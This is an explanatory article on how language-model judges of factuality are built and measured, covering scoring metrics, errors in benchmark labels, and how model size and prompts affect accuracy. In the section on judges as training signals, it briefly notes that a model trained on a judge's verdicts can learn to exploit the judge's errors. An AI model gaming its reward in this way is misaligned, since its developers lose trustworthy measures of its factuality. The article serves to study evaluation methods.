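# How model size, prompts, pretraining data and fine-tuning data affect the accuracy of language models as judges of factuality

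## What does an LLM evaluator of factuality do, and how is its accuracy measured?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. LLMs answer questions and summarise documents fluently, but some of what they write is false or goes beyond the documents they were given. People can check only a small part of this output by hand, so developers and researchers use other language models for much of the checking. An LLM evaluator of factuality, or judge, is a language model that returns a verdict on whether a text is factual, or whether it agrees with a document or a known answer.

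In the simplest case, a judge checks one claim against one source and returns one verdict. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented news item in which TechCorp took in $2.1 billion in its third quarter, when analysts had expected $2.3 billion. A model's summary says that TechCorp exceeded expectations. A judge given both texts should return "inconsistent", because revenue fell short of expectations. If the summary also gave the year the company was founded, that detail would count as an inconsistency too, even if the year were right, because the article doesn't mention it. Inconsistency covers both content that contradicts the source and content that the source does not support. Many papers call both "hallucination", though their exact definitions differ.

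*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) defines the task as a function M(D, c), which maps a document D and a claim c to 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported). If there are several documents, the claim counts as supported when at least one of them supports it. Reaching a single verdict can require several steps. In the paper's example, a one-sentence summary of an interview states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. That sentence contains four facts, and one of them is unsupported because the expert in the transcript accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. To return the right verdict, a judge has to split the sentence into its facts and combine remarks by two speakers.

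### Three kinds of judgement

In source-grounded judgement, the judge decides whether a supplied document supports a claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. In reference-based judgement, the judge decides whether a candidate answer to a question matches a supplied correct answer. In world-fact judgement, the judge has no document and must use what it learned in training to decide whether a statement is true.

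The same answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The table adds a reference answer to their example.

| Kind of judgement | What the judge receives with the reply | Correct verdict |
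|---|---|---|
| Source-grounded | The passage about Baker Street | Inconsistent |
| Reference-based | The question and the reference answer "221B Baker Street" | Incorrect |
| World-fact | The question alone | True |

If the reference answer were "he has no real address", only the middle verdict would change. A reference-based judge should follow its reference even when the reference is wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with false ones and found that many judges fail to do this.

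Researchers can mix up these criteria without noticing, because they all produce a yes-or-no label. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines two that are often confused in benchmarks. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts, or a specific claim that is false. A correct answer that includes a true detail missing from the short reference is therefore a hallucination under the first definition but not under the second.

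One experiment tested how much the choice of criterion matters by comparing seven LLM judges with a person's labels of factual correctness for 900 answers. When prompted to check whether the reference supported each answer, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of the 300 answers written by Mistral-7B and missed no hallucinations. When prompted to check factual correctness instead, it wrongly flagged only 40 but missed 17 hallucinations. The same change of prompt reduced Claude Opus 4.7's false alarms only from 28 to 24. GPT-5.4's 144 flags count as errors only because the human labels were based on factual correctness, and it may have applied the first prompt more literally than Opus did. A judge's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which criterion the labels follow.

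### Four things that can differ between two judges

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Judges in current use range from models with under a billion parameters to larger ones whose developers do not publish the number.

The prompt is the text that the judge receives when judging. It contains the instruction and the material to check. A few-shot prompt also includes some solved examples, while a zero-shot prompt has none. Either kind may ask for a chain of thought, which is reasoning that the judge writes before its verdict.

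The other two factors are pretraining data and fine-tuning data. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Much of the information about the world that it can later produce comes from this stage. Researchers call this information parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters rather than supplied in the prompt. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. One form, instruction tuning, uses many kinds of request paired with good responses to produce a model that follows instructions in general. Another form, task-specific fine-tuning, uses examples of one job, such as pairs of documents and claims labelled "supported" or "unsupported". Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 770 million parameters, on 35,000 such pairs. The result is a specialised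 verifier, a model fine-tuned only to check claims against documents.

### Where developers use such judges

LLM evaluators of factuality are used most visibly in benchmarks. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses automated judges to score every answer in four tests of factuality, which range from questions about images to long answers that must stay within a given document. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on long documents, uses three judges. One checks whether the tested model pointed to the right regions of a page, another whether the facts it extracted agree with the evidence, and a third whether its final answer matches the gold answer. Both groups first compared their judges with human labels.

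Operators also use judges to check the output of live systems. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches documents and a model answers from them, so a source-grounded judge can check each answer against those documents before a user acts on it. Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, call such verifiers the last line of defence for LLM agents, and argue that a binary label alone gives operators nothing to audit.

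A verdict can also serve as a training signal. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two such rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce whatever scores well. One is based on splitting a response into claims and checking each against retrieved evidence. The other is all-or-nothing and depends on whether any part of the response contradicts the evidence. In *MARCH* (2026), the checking model answers the questions again from the source documents without access to the original response, because a checker with access to the response tends to approve it. The judge's errors matter more in training than elsewhere because the model being trained can learn to exploit them.

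### Measuring accuracy

To measure a judge, researchers run it on texts that people have already labelled and count four outcomes. Take "inconsistent" as the positive class. True positives (TP) are inconsistent texts that the judge flags, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. True negatives (TN) are consistent texts that it passes, and false positives (FP) are its false alarms. The three common scores are:

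Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

Macro F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. When one class is rare, a judge can score high by always giving the more common verdict. For example, if nine texts in ten are consistent, a judge that passes every text has an accuracy of 90%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of inconsistent texts caught and the share of consistent texts passed, so this judge would score 50%, the same as random guessing.

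F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of actual cases that are flagged). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. One of the FACTS judges, which checks answers about images for contradictions, had an F1 of 86.3 on answers without a contradiction and 70.1 on answers with one, so its macro F1 was 78.2.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that balanced accuracy is the right score for choosing a judge that will compare models. Let x be the true share of inconsistent texts in a model's output, TPR the share of these that the judge catches, and FPR the share of consistent texts that it wrongly flags. The judge will then report a share of

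y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x)

If two models' true shares differ by Δx, their reported shares differ by (TPR − FPR) · Δx. The factor TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so a judge with 80% balanced accuracy shrinks a true gap of 10 points to 6. Accuracy and macro F1 have no such fixed relation to the gap, because both change with the mix of classes in the test set.

In one of their cases, 8.3% of the texts were violations. One judge had better accuracy (90% against 85%) and macro F1, while the other had better balanced accuracy (81% against 75%) and would have preserved more of a true difference between two models. In their simulation of 100,000 choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, against 70.7% for macro F1 and 67.5% for accuracy. The simulated judges' error rates were drawn at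 random between 0 and 1, a far wider range than among real candidates, so the advantage may differ in size among real judges. The derivation also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on both models' texts.

Many judges produce a score or a probability before they produce a verdict. The judge flags a text when its probability of inconsistency exceeds a decision threshold, usually 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more inconsistencies but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of inconsistent texts caught against the share of consistent texts wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area under it (AUROC) measures how well the scores rank texts, regardless of the threshold. Some researchers tune the threshold separately on each dataset. Tang and colleagues kept theirs at the midpoint of the score range because they wanted a checker that people could apply to new tasks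 without tuning.

### Two judges with the same balanced accuracy

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single score can leave out. It compares five decision models with gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose generative model from OpenAI. A decision model takes a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option, without generating any text. The five include pplx, from Perplexity, and jev, from TypeSafe AI.

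One test used 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and data descriptions that models wrote from supplied sources. Human annotators had found hallucinations in 943 of the responses and none in the other 1,732. pplx missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others. gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

pplx caught 646 of the 943 responses with errors (68.5%) and passed 1,677 of the 1,732 clean responses (96.8%). Its balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates, 82.7%. The generative model, gpt-6-sol, caught 887 of the responses with errors (94.1%) but passed only 1,234 of the clean ones (71.2%), which also averages to 82.7%. Raw accuracy is higher for pplx, which misjudged 352 responses (297 missed and 55 wrongly flagged), than for gpt-6-sol, which misjudged 554 (56 missed and 498 wrongly flagged).

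| Judge | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 297 | 55 | 86.8% | 82.7% | 84.5% |
| jev | 194 | 249 | 83.4% | 82.5% | 82.1% |
| gpt-6-sol | 56 | 498 | 79.3% | 82.7% | 78.9% |

pplx has higher raw accuracy than gpt-6-sol because most responses in the test set are clean. If half the responses were hallucinated, the two judges would tie. If 80% were hallucinated, gpt-6-sol would be right about 89% of the time and pplx about 74%.

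The choice between them depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a retrieval system hallucinated in 100 of every 1,000 answers, then at the measured rates pplx would catch about 69 of the hallucinations and hold back 29 good answers, while gpt-6-sol would catch about 94 and hold back 259. A hospital might accept losing more good answers to catch more hallucinations, but the operator of a shopping assistant probably would not. Neither judge accurately estimates how common hallucination is. The true share in the test set was 35%, but pplx flagged 26% of the responses and gpt-6-sol flagged 52%. Part of the difference between the judges may come from applying the same cut-off of 0.5 to both, although one flags responses more readily than the other.

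### Current accuracy by type of error

The RAGTruth test was one of five tests by Liu and colleagues, who assembled 9,852 items from six existing datasets and treated each type of error as a separate yes-or-no task. All judges received the same material and the same definition of the error. Detecting context inconsistency is source-grounded judgement, while detecting the two factual types of error is world-fact judgement. Logical inconsistency means that a text contradicts itself, and instruction inconsistency means that a response breaks an explicit instruction. The table gives balanced accuracy.

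| Type of error | Items | With the error | Weakest and best decision model | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 1,621 | 344 | 67.8% to 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Factual fabrication | 1,616 | 339 | 70.5% to 82.7% | 82.0% |
| Context inconsistency | 2,675 | 943 | 64.0% to 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Logical inconsistency | 1,646 | 538 | 58.5% to 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Instruction inconsistency | 2,294 | 1,600 | 54.2% to 71.1% | 78.9% |

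No single judge reaches 83% on any type, but the decision models are much cheaper. All 9,852 verdicts cost about $0.21 with pplx and $30.80 with gpt-6-sol. Combining judges helps a little on some types. When jev judged the fifth of the RAGTruth items on which pplx was least confident, and pplx judged the rest, balanced accuracy rose to 84.6%. It was 84.2% when the researchers used separate items to choose what share to pass to jev.

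The averages depend heavily on where the texts came from. For the factual types, one dataset (FAVABench) holds real responses in which people marked the errors, and the other (HADTest) holds responses into which GPT-4o had inserted a single error. Every judge did better on the inserted errors. On factual contradiction, gpt-6-sol scored 80.4% on HADTest and 67.3% on FAVABench. On fabrication, pplx scored 94.8% on HADTest and 63.8% on FAVABench. Inserted errors may be easier to find, though the datasets differ in other ways and mistakes in the human labels could account for some of the gap.

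Sparse errors are also harder to detect. On RAGTruth, pplx caught 96% of responses with three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one, while gpt-6-sol caught 91% of those with one. The accuracy of pplx also depended on which model wrote the response. Its balanced accuracy was 85% on text by Llama-2 models but 54%, barely above guessing, on text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The generative judge stayed close to 80% on both. The formula for reported differences assumes equal error rates, which would not hold if a developer used pplx to compare a Llama-2 system with a GPT-4 system.

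An evaluator's high confidence in a verdict is only weak evidence that the verdict is correct. On average over the five types, gpt-6-sol gave a confidence of 90% or more to 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of its wrong ones.

A judge's accuracy can depend as much on the information it is given as on which model it is. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models on JudgeBench, where the judge picks the correct one of two answers. Without a reference, they scored between 66.6% and 84.6%. The models were also tested with a short reference, written by GPT-5.6, that supplied the answer for the judge to check each option against. The weakest model, with 4 billion parameters, gained the most from this, rising from 66.6% to 88.0%, while jev rose from 82.3% to 91.4%.

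The decision-models study has only one prompt for each type of error, and most of its judges have no published size. One pair, pplx and Cloudflare's decision model clef, has the same size, 27 billion parameters. Both models received the same instructions and the same RAGTruth responses, but pplx had a balanced accuracy of 82.7% and clef 68.2%. Something other than parameter count or prompt wording therefore accounts for the gap of more than 14 points. Liu and colleagues did not vary the training data, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning.

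## How far can the benchmark labels be trusted?

Some of the human labels that researchers use to score judges are wrong. If the wrong labels fall at random, they hide differences between judges. Let a be a judge's true accuracy and e the share of wrong labels. The verdict matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

Measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a share e of true/false labels is wrong at random, the measured accuracy gap between two judges is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 7% of the labels wrong, a perfect judge would score 93%, and a true gap of 5 points would look like 4.3.

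Wrong labels can also reverse the ranking of two judges if one tends to make the same mistakes as the labellers. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 texts have the wrong label, and that judges A and B each judge 860 of the other 940 correctly. A also judges all 60 mislabelled texts correctly, while B judges only 20 of them correctly and repeats the labellers' mistake on the other 40. A's true accuracy is 92% and B's is 88%, but measured against the labels, A scores 86% and B scores 90%. This can happen when developers fine-tune a specialised verifier on labels with the same faults as the test labels.

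Other labels are disputable rather than wrong. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article which reports that in 1963 the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket. A model's summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. The article never explains that the winner receives a green jacket, so the right label depends on how much outside knowledge a labeller may use. Ding and colleagues gave a separate label to sentences that follow from the document only with the help of outside knowledge. About 9% of the 2,044 summary sentences in their benchmark received this label. Most benchmarks have only two labels, and their instructions often leave labellers to choose between them for such sentences.

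### Rechecking 1,749 examples from 14 datasets

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested how much such labels affect a ranking of judges. They drew on 14 public datasets for judging claims against a source. Eleven came from LLM-AggreFact, Tang and colleagues' collection. The others were SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that combine facts from several documents) and CoverBench (claims about tables and other complex material).

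They first removed statements that no reader could verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where nothing shows what "this" refers to. Llama 3.1 405B made the selection from the statement alone and removed about 42% of the examples. A second filter removed another 3% that largely copied the document. The remaining sample had 1,749 examples, half labelled "attributable" (the document supports the statement) and half "not attributable". The recheck then had three steps:

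1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example with a zero-shot prompt and explained their verdicts. On 40% of the examples, at least one verdict differed from the human label.
2. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as three separate judges, assessed the explanations. One judge checked that the explanation covered every part of the statement, another that the verdict followed from the reasoning, and the third that each step was sound. Only 344 examples had an explanation that passed all three.
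3. Five of the researchers reviewed these 344, with two people on each. They read the document, the statement and the model's explanation, and answered whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

If both reviewers accepted the reasoning and saw nothing debatable, the original label counted as wrong. If both rejected it and saw nothing debatable, the example counted as a model error. Everything else counted as ambiguous. The reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, so they revisited many of the conflicts to correct slips. They finally classified 117 examples as mislabelled, 159 as ambiguous and only 68 as model errors.

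Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 labels and set aside the 159 ambiguous examples. The remaining 1,590 examples became a benchmark called CLEARFACTS, and the ambiguous ones, with their original labels, became GRAYFACTS. The most common cause of ambiguity was incomplete or indirect context (38%), followed by vague wording (30%), a need for outside knowledge (20%) and rounded numbers (10%). In one football report, for example, a reader has to know that "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same club.

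Mislabelled and ambiguous examples together made up 16% of the sample. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the full datasets, because they had filtered the statements, balanced the labels and reviewed only part of the sample. The full datasets could well be worse, because the filter had removed many vague statements and nobody reread the 1,405 examples that never reached step 3. Ding and colleagues later reused the method without step 2, because they found that this step reduced the share of label errors caught. Some of the roughly 350 disputed examples that step 2 discarded were therefore probably mislabelled too.

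### The ranking before and after

The table gives zero-shot macro F1, with ranks in brackets. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models that flagged examples, to avoid bias. "R1" marks open models that their developer trained further on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. MiniCheck 7B is the only specialised verifier.

| Evaluator | Before correction | CLEARFACTS | Change | GRAYFACTS |
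|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | +10.0 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | +7.8 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | +12.7 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | +12.1 | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | +12.0 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) | +12.3 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 (7) | 79.5 (7) | +11.8 | 10.6 |
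| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 (8) | 78.1 (8) | +11.2 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | +8.2 | 13.5 |

Correcting the labels moved MiniCheck 7B from second place to fifth. It had been 0.7 points ahead of o1 and ended up 4.2 points behind. The other two places it lost mean less, because it trails R1-Llama by half a point, or about eight examples, and ties with Qwen2.5 32B to one decimal place. The top model and the bottom four kept their ranks. The correction therefore reordered judges whose scores were already close, while the large differences remained.

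On GRAYFACTS, Llama 3.1 8B scores above the much stronger o1, and nearly all the scores are far worse than random guessing. Seo and colleagues suggest that the source datasets label ambiguous cases by different conventions, but the way they built the set offers a simpler explanation. An example could enter GRAYFACTS only if a strong model had disagreed with its label, so any model that judges as these flagging models do will score close to zero. Given that o1 called about 86% of the examples attributable, its score of 9.4 is possible only if at least three-quarters of the original labels were "not attributable". MiniCheck 7B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, and each called only 56% attributable. Scores on GRAYFACTS mostly reflect how often a judge disagrees with the flagging models, so they are not a measure of skill.

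### Does the recheck favour models like the ones that chose the examples?

People reread only the labels that models had flagged, which favours judges that agree with those models. Suppose 200 ambiguous examples have effectively random labels, and the flagging models match the label on 100 and differ on the other 100. Reviewers see only the second group, find it ambiguous and remove it. On the remaining 100 examples, a judge that gives the same verdicts as the flagging models scores 100%, while a judge with different but equally defensible verdicts still scores about 50%. Wrong labels can favour the same judges. If all four flagging models make the same mistake as the labeller, nobody corrects the label, and a judge that gets the example right loses the point.

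Excluding the four models from the ranking does not remove this effect, because other models in it resemble them. o1 comes from the same developer as o3-mini and GPT-4o. All eight general-purpose models in the table also received the same zero-shot instruction as the flagging models, while MiniCheck did not. If that instruction encourages a lenient reading of "attributable", it does so for all eight. Most of the corrected labels did change from "not attributable" to "attributable", and CLEARFACTS has 897 "attributable" examples and 693 "not attributable" ones. The reviewers had also just read a model's argument for its verdict, which may have swayed them.

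The gains don't clearly show whether the recheck favoured models like the ones that flagged examples for review. MiniCheck gained least, which fits that explanation. But Llama 3.1 8B, from the same family as a flagging model, gained almost as little, and Qwen2.5 32B, from an unrelated developer, gained nearly as much as o1. Stronger judges should also gain more when labels improve. MiniCheck's fall below o1 probably reflects a real difference in accuracy, but the size of that difference is uncertain. If people who had seen no model output reread a random sample of the 1,405 unreviewed examples, the results would show how much the selection of examples for review matters.

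Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, removed one of these weaknesses. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets and combined the verdicts of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 under four prompts. Where the combined verdict differed from the label, two experts reviewed the example without seeing the verdict or the label. They found that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. For example, one passage calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the original labeller had marked the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with it.

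After the correction, GPT-4 rose from third to first of nine judges, and its AUROC increased from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a small model fine-tuned on the original labels, fell from second to eighth, and its AUROC dropped from 0.84 to 0.80. Nahum and colleagues suggest that it had learned the labellers' habits. Of the texts with wrong labels, 58% were actually consistent, but DeBERTa called only 36% consistent, close to the share it called consistent among the other texts. In this it resembles judge B in the invented example above. The selection problem remains, because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had chosen the examples for review and also climbed furthest in the ranking.

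Blind review by experts is also imperfect. The two experts agreed on 76% of the disputed examples before discussing them and 93% afterward. When they changed a label, 69% of the time they changed it from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one expert had noticed an error that the other had missed.

### A reassessment with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, repeated the exercise with newer models and two datasets of news summaries. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each summary for unsupported content, gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported words they found. A summary became a candidate for human review if the two models and the dataset label did not all agree. Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 such summaries in QAGS-C, which has 235 in total, and the first 100 of the 242 in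 SummEval, which has 1,600. They assumed that the other 142 would have followed the same pattern, so the final SummEval figures are estimates.

| Accuracy | QAGS-C before | QAGS-C after | SummEval before | SummEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% | 88.7% | about 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% | 86.9% | about 90.7% |

Both models scored higher on both datasets than they had with the original labels, but the gaps between them also changed. Gemini's lead on QAGS-C grew from 1.7 points to 6.0, while GPT-5 Mini's lead on SummEval shrank from 1.8 points to 0.3. The original labels therefore gave misleading estimates of how much the models differed.

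This review was less independent than the one by Nahum and colleagues. The reviewers saw the original label and both models' reasons and quotations, and they applied their own definitions of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, the case was decided by a majority of five votes, two of which came from the models under test. When a model disputed a label by quoting an error, the reviewers agreed with the model in 16 of 17 cases on QAGS-C and 56 of 61 on SummEval. When a model disputed a label because it found no error, they agreed with it in 6 of 24 and 22 of 39. Errors may be easier to confirm once someone has pointed to them, but a quotation can also persuade a reader to see an error in a harmless phrase.

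The corrections also shifted the labels in the opposite direction from those in CLEARFACTS, raising the share of summaries labelled as hallucinated from 51.9% to 56.2% on QAGS-C and from 18.4% to 20.5% on SummEval. Rechecks by different people, using different models and instructions, do not consistently make the labels stricter or more lenient.

### The same judge on another dataset

Even with accurate labels, a judge's score on one dataset may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five judges on the 14 parts of LLM-AggreFact. MiniCheck 7B and GPT-4 Turbo had nearly the same average balanced accuracy, 77.4% and 76.2%, but they often flagged different claims as unsupported. On five of the 14 parts, the two judges agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts'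 questions, GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck 7B's two rates were nearly the reverse.

These differences affect estimates of how often a system makes errors. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the error rate by 12.3 points and a smaller MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2, although their balanced accuracy was the same. On RAGTruth, the judges consistently overestimated error rates. A developer can't know in advance whether a judge will overestimate or underestimate the error rate on new material.

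Part of the reason is that judges rely on shared wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the document's phrases, and they tended to reject heavily paraphrased claims that were supported. A dataset's writing style therefore affects a judge's score. Differences in labelling rules may also contribute. In the versions Atasoy and colleagues used, a SummEval summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it full marks, while in QAGS-C a majority is enough for each sentence. Godbole and Jia assumed the labels were accurate, so some of the apparent poor transfer may reflect different labelling standards between datasets.

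Labelled examples from the new setting help correct a judge's estimates of error rates. On answers to web search questions in RAGTruth, MiniCheck 7B's estimates were off by 14.4 points on average. Godbole and Jia then adjusted its decision threshold until its estimate matched the labelled error rate for one system, and its average error on the other systems fell to 3.4 points. When they instead chose the threshold that maximised balanced accuracy, the error rose to 20.2 points.

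For long documents, benchmark builders must also choose how to combine many sentence labels into one label for a summary. *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) scored 11 judges on four datasets against two kinds of label. A binary label marks a summary as inconsistent if any part of it is, while a continuous label gives the share of its content that is consistent. On LongEval, a set of 80 summaries, the two kinds of label came from the same human judgements but gave different rankings of the judges. A 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model had the lowest balanced accuracy of all 11 judges on the binary labels (68.7%) but the highest correlation with the continuous ones (0.94). InFusE, an older specialised checker, tied for the highest balanced accuracy (84.7%) but had the lowest correlation (0.72).

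The judges' agreement with human labels also depended on which models had written the summaries. On another dataset, UniSumEval, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human labels at 0.54 for summaries by older models, but at 0.02 for summaries by proprietary LLMs. Gemini's correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.14. Zhong and Litman attribute these drops to subtler errors in the proprietary LLMs' summaries. Better summaries also contain fewer errors, so their scores vary less and a few wrong labels can hide a real correlation. A ranking of judges based on older models' summaries is weak evidence of how they will rank on current models' output.

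### What to check before believing a small gap

A gap of a point or two between judges may be due to chance, and a paper needs a paired test to show otherwise. On CLEARFACTS, Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads o1 by 0.6 points, or about 10 examples out of 1,590. The two agreed on 85.3% of the set and differed on about 234 examples, of which Claude was right on roughly 122 and o1 on 112. A fair coin tossed 234 times would give a split at least that uneven more than half the time. McNemar's test, a paired test, makes this comparison exactly, using only the examples on which one judge is right and the other wrong. Valjakka and colleagues used it to compare prompts and found that a clearer definition of hallucination made GPT-5 Mini significantly more accurate, but a longer version of the same definition did not.

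The statistical test accounts for sampling error but not for faulty labels, so the source of the labels also matters. The labelling rule should match the question both judges were asked. If one judge was trained on labels from the same source, or helped to choose which labels people rechecked, a small lead for that judge is weak evidence that it is more accurate. The lead should also appear on more than one dataset, with the two error rates reported separately.

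The difference in accuracy between two judges depends only on the examples where their verdicts differ, because when they agree, both gain or lose the same point whatever the correct label is. The most informative check is therefore to have people relabel just those examples without seeing either verdict or the original label. No third model influences which examples are chosen, and the check is often practical. Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes per example, so relabeling the 234 examples where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 differ would take each reviewer about 16 hours.

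## What did the study that examined all four factors find?

Early studies of LLM judges mostly used proprietary models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI had not published the size or training data of either, so researchers could not relate their accuracy to these factors. Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2024), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation of Summarisation in the Era of Large Language Models*, added nine open models of known size and origin, and examined size, prompts, pretraining data and fine-tuning data together. In every test, a model judged a summary's factual consistency with its source. The scores below come from the study's February 2024 version. They are dated, because all the models are from 2023 and several generations behind current judges.

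### News test set, models and prompts

The news summaries come from AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang, Goyal and colleagues assembled from nine existing datasets for *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022). Its test set has about 4,500 summaries of articles from two collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail summaries often copy the article's wording, while XSum summaries paraphrase more. Within each collection, the benchmark groups summaries by the type of system that wrote them: old systems, early models that used the Transformer (the network design behind today's LLMs), and fine-tuned models that were recent in 2022.

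The share of consistent summaries ranges from 7% to 90% across the six groups, so Luo and colleagues calculated balanced accuracy for each group and weighted the results by group size. Almost half the weight falls on CNN/DailyMail summaries by old systems, whose errors are often obvious. ChatGPT scored 78.4% on that group but only 54.4% on CNN/DailyMail summaries by recent models. For this reason, Tang, Goyal and colleagues had advised researchers to test on recent models' summaries. Luo and colleagues preferred to report every group, because most judges did better on recent XSum summaries than on older ones.

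The 11 judges were ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), GPT-4 and nine open models built on Meta's Llama or Llama 2. Llama 2-Chat is Meta's own chat model. Vicuna is a chat model fine-tuned on conversations that users shared online. Its version 1.3 is built on Llama and version 1.5 on Llama 2. Orca 2 is Microsoft's fine-tuned Llama 2.

Each judge received up to four prompts. The first zero-shot prompt defined consistency and asked for "yes" or "no", and the second also asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The two few-shot prompts added one consistent and one inconsistent example from the same collection as the test article, and one of these prompts included written reasoning for the examples. If an input was too long for a model, or OpenAI's filter blocked it, the researchers counted the answer as wrong. The table gives overall balanced accuracy on news, and CoT stands for chain of thought.

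| Judge | Zero-shot | Zero-shot CoT | Few-shot | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.3 7B | 48.2 | 47.7 | – | – |
| Vicuna 1.3 13B | 48.4 | 48.2 | – | – |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 53.3 | 49.6 | 52.3 | 50.8 |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 55.4 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 50.9 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 47.8 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 52.2 | 50.5 | 44.5 | 49.0 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 54.4 | 53.0 | 53.4 | 50.4 |
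| Orca 2 7B | 50.1 | 51.5 | 51.6 | 47.9 |
| Orca 2 13B | 51.2 | 53.4 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| ChatGPT | 69.0 | 66.6 | 71.8 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 69.2 | 70.7 |

No open model scored far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Some gave answers that were self-contradictory, relied on a wrong meaning of "consistency" or were off topic. Because the open models could barely do the task, the same factors could matter more or less for a model that judges accurately. The gap between the open and proprietary models is much larger than any gap among the open ones, but it can't be attributed to any one factor because OpenAI's models may differ from the others in size, pretraining data and fine-tuning data.

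### Size

The size comparisons are among the best controlled in the study because the models within a series share a prompt, a fine-tuning recipe and, as far as the developers report, pretraining data. With both zero-shot prompts, the 13-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter model in all four series, by 0.2 to 4.5 points. Llama 2-Chat gained another 2.2 to 2.5 points between 13 and 70 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues concluded that size generally helps but that the benefit may be limited, since a tenfold increase raised Llama 2-Chat's score by only 2.8 points with the chain-of-thought prompt.

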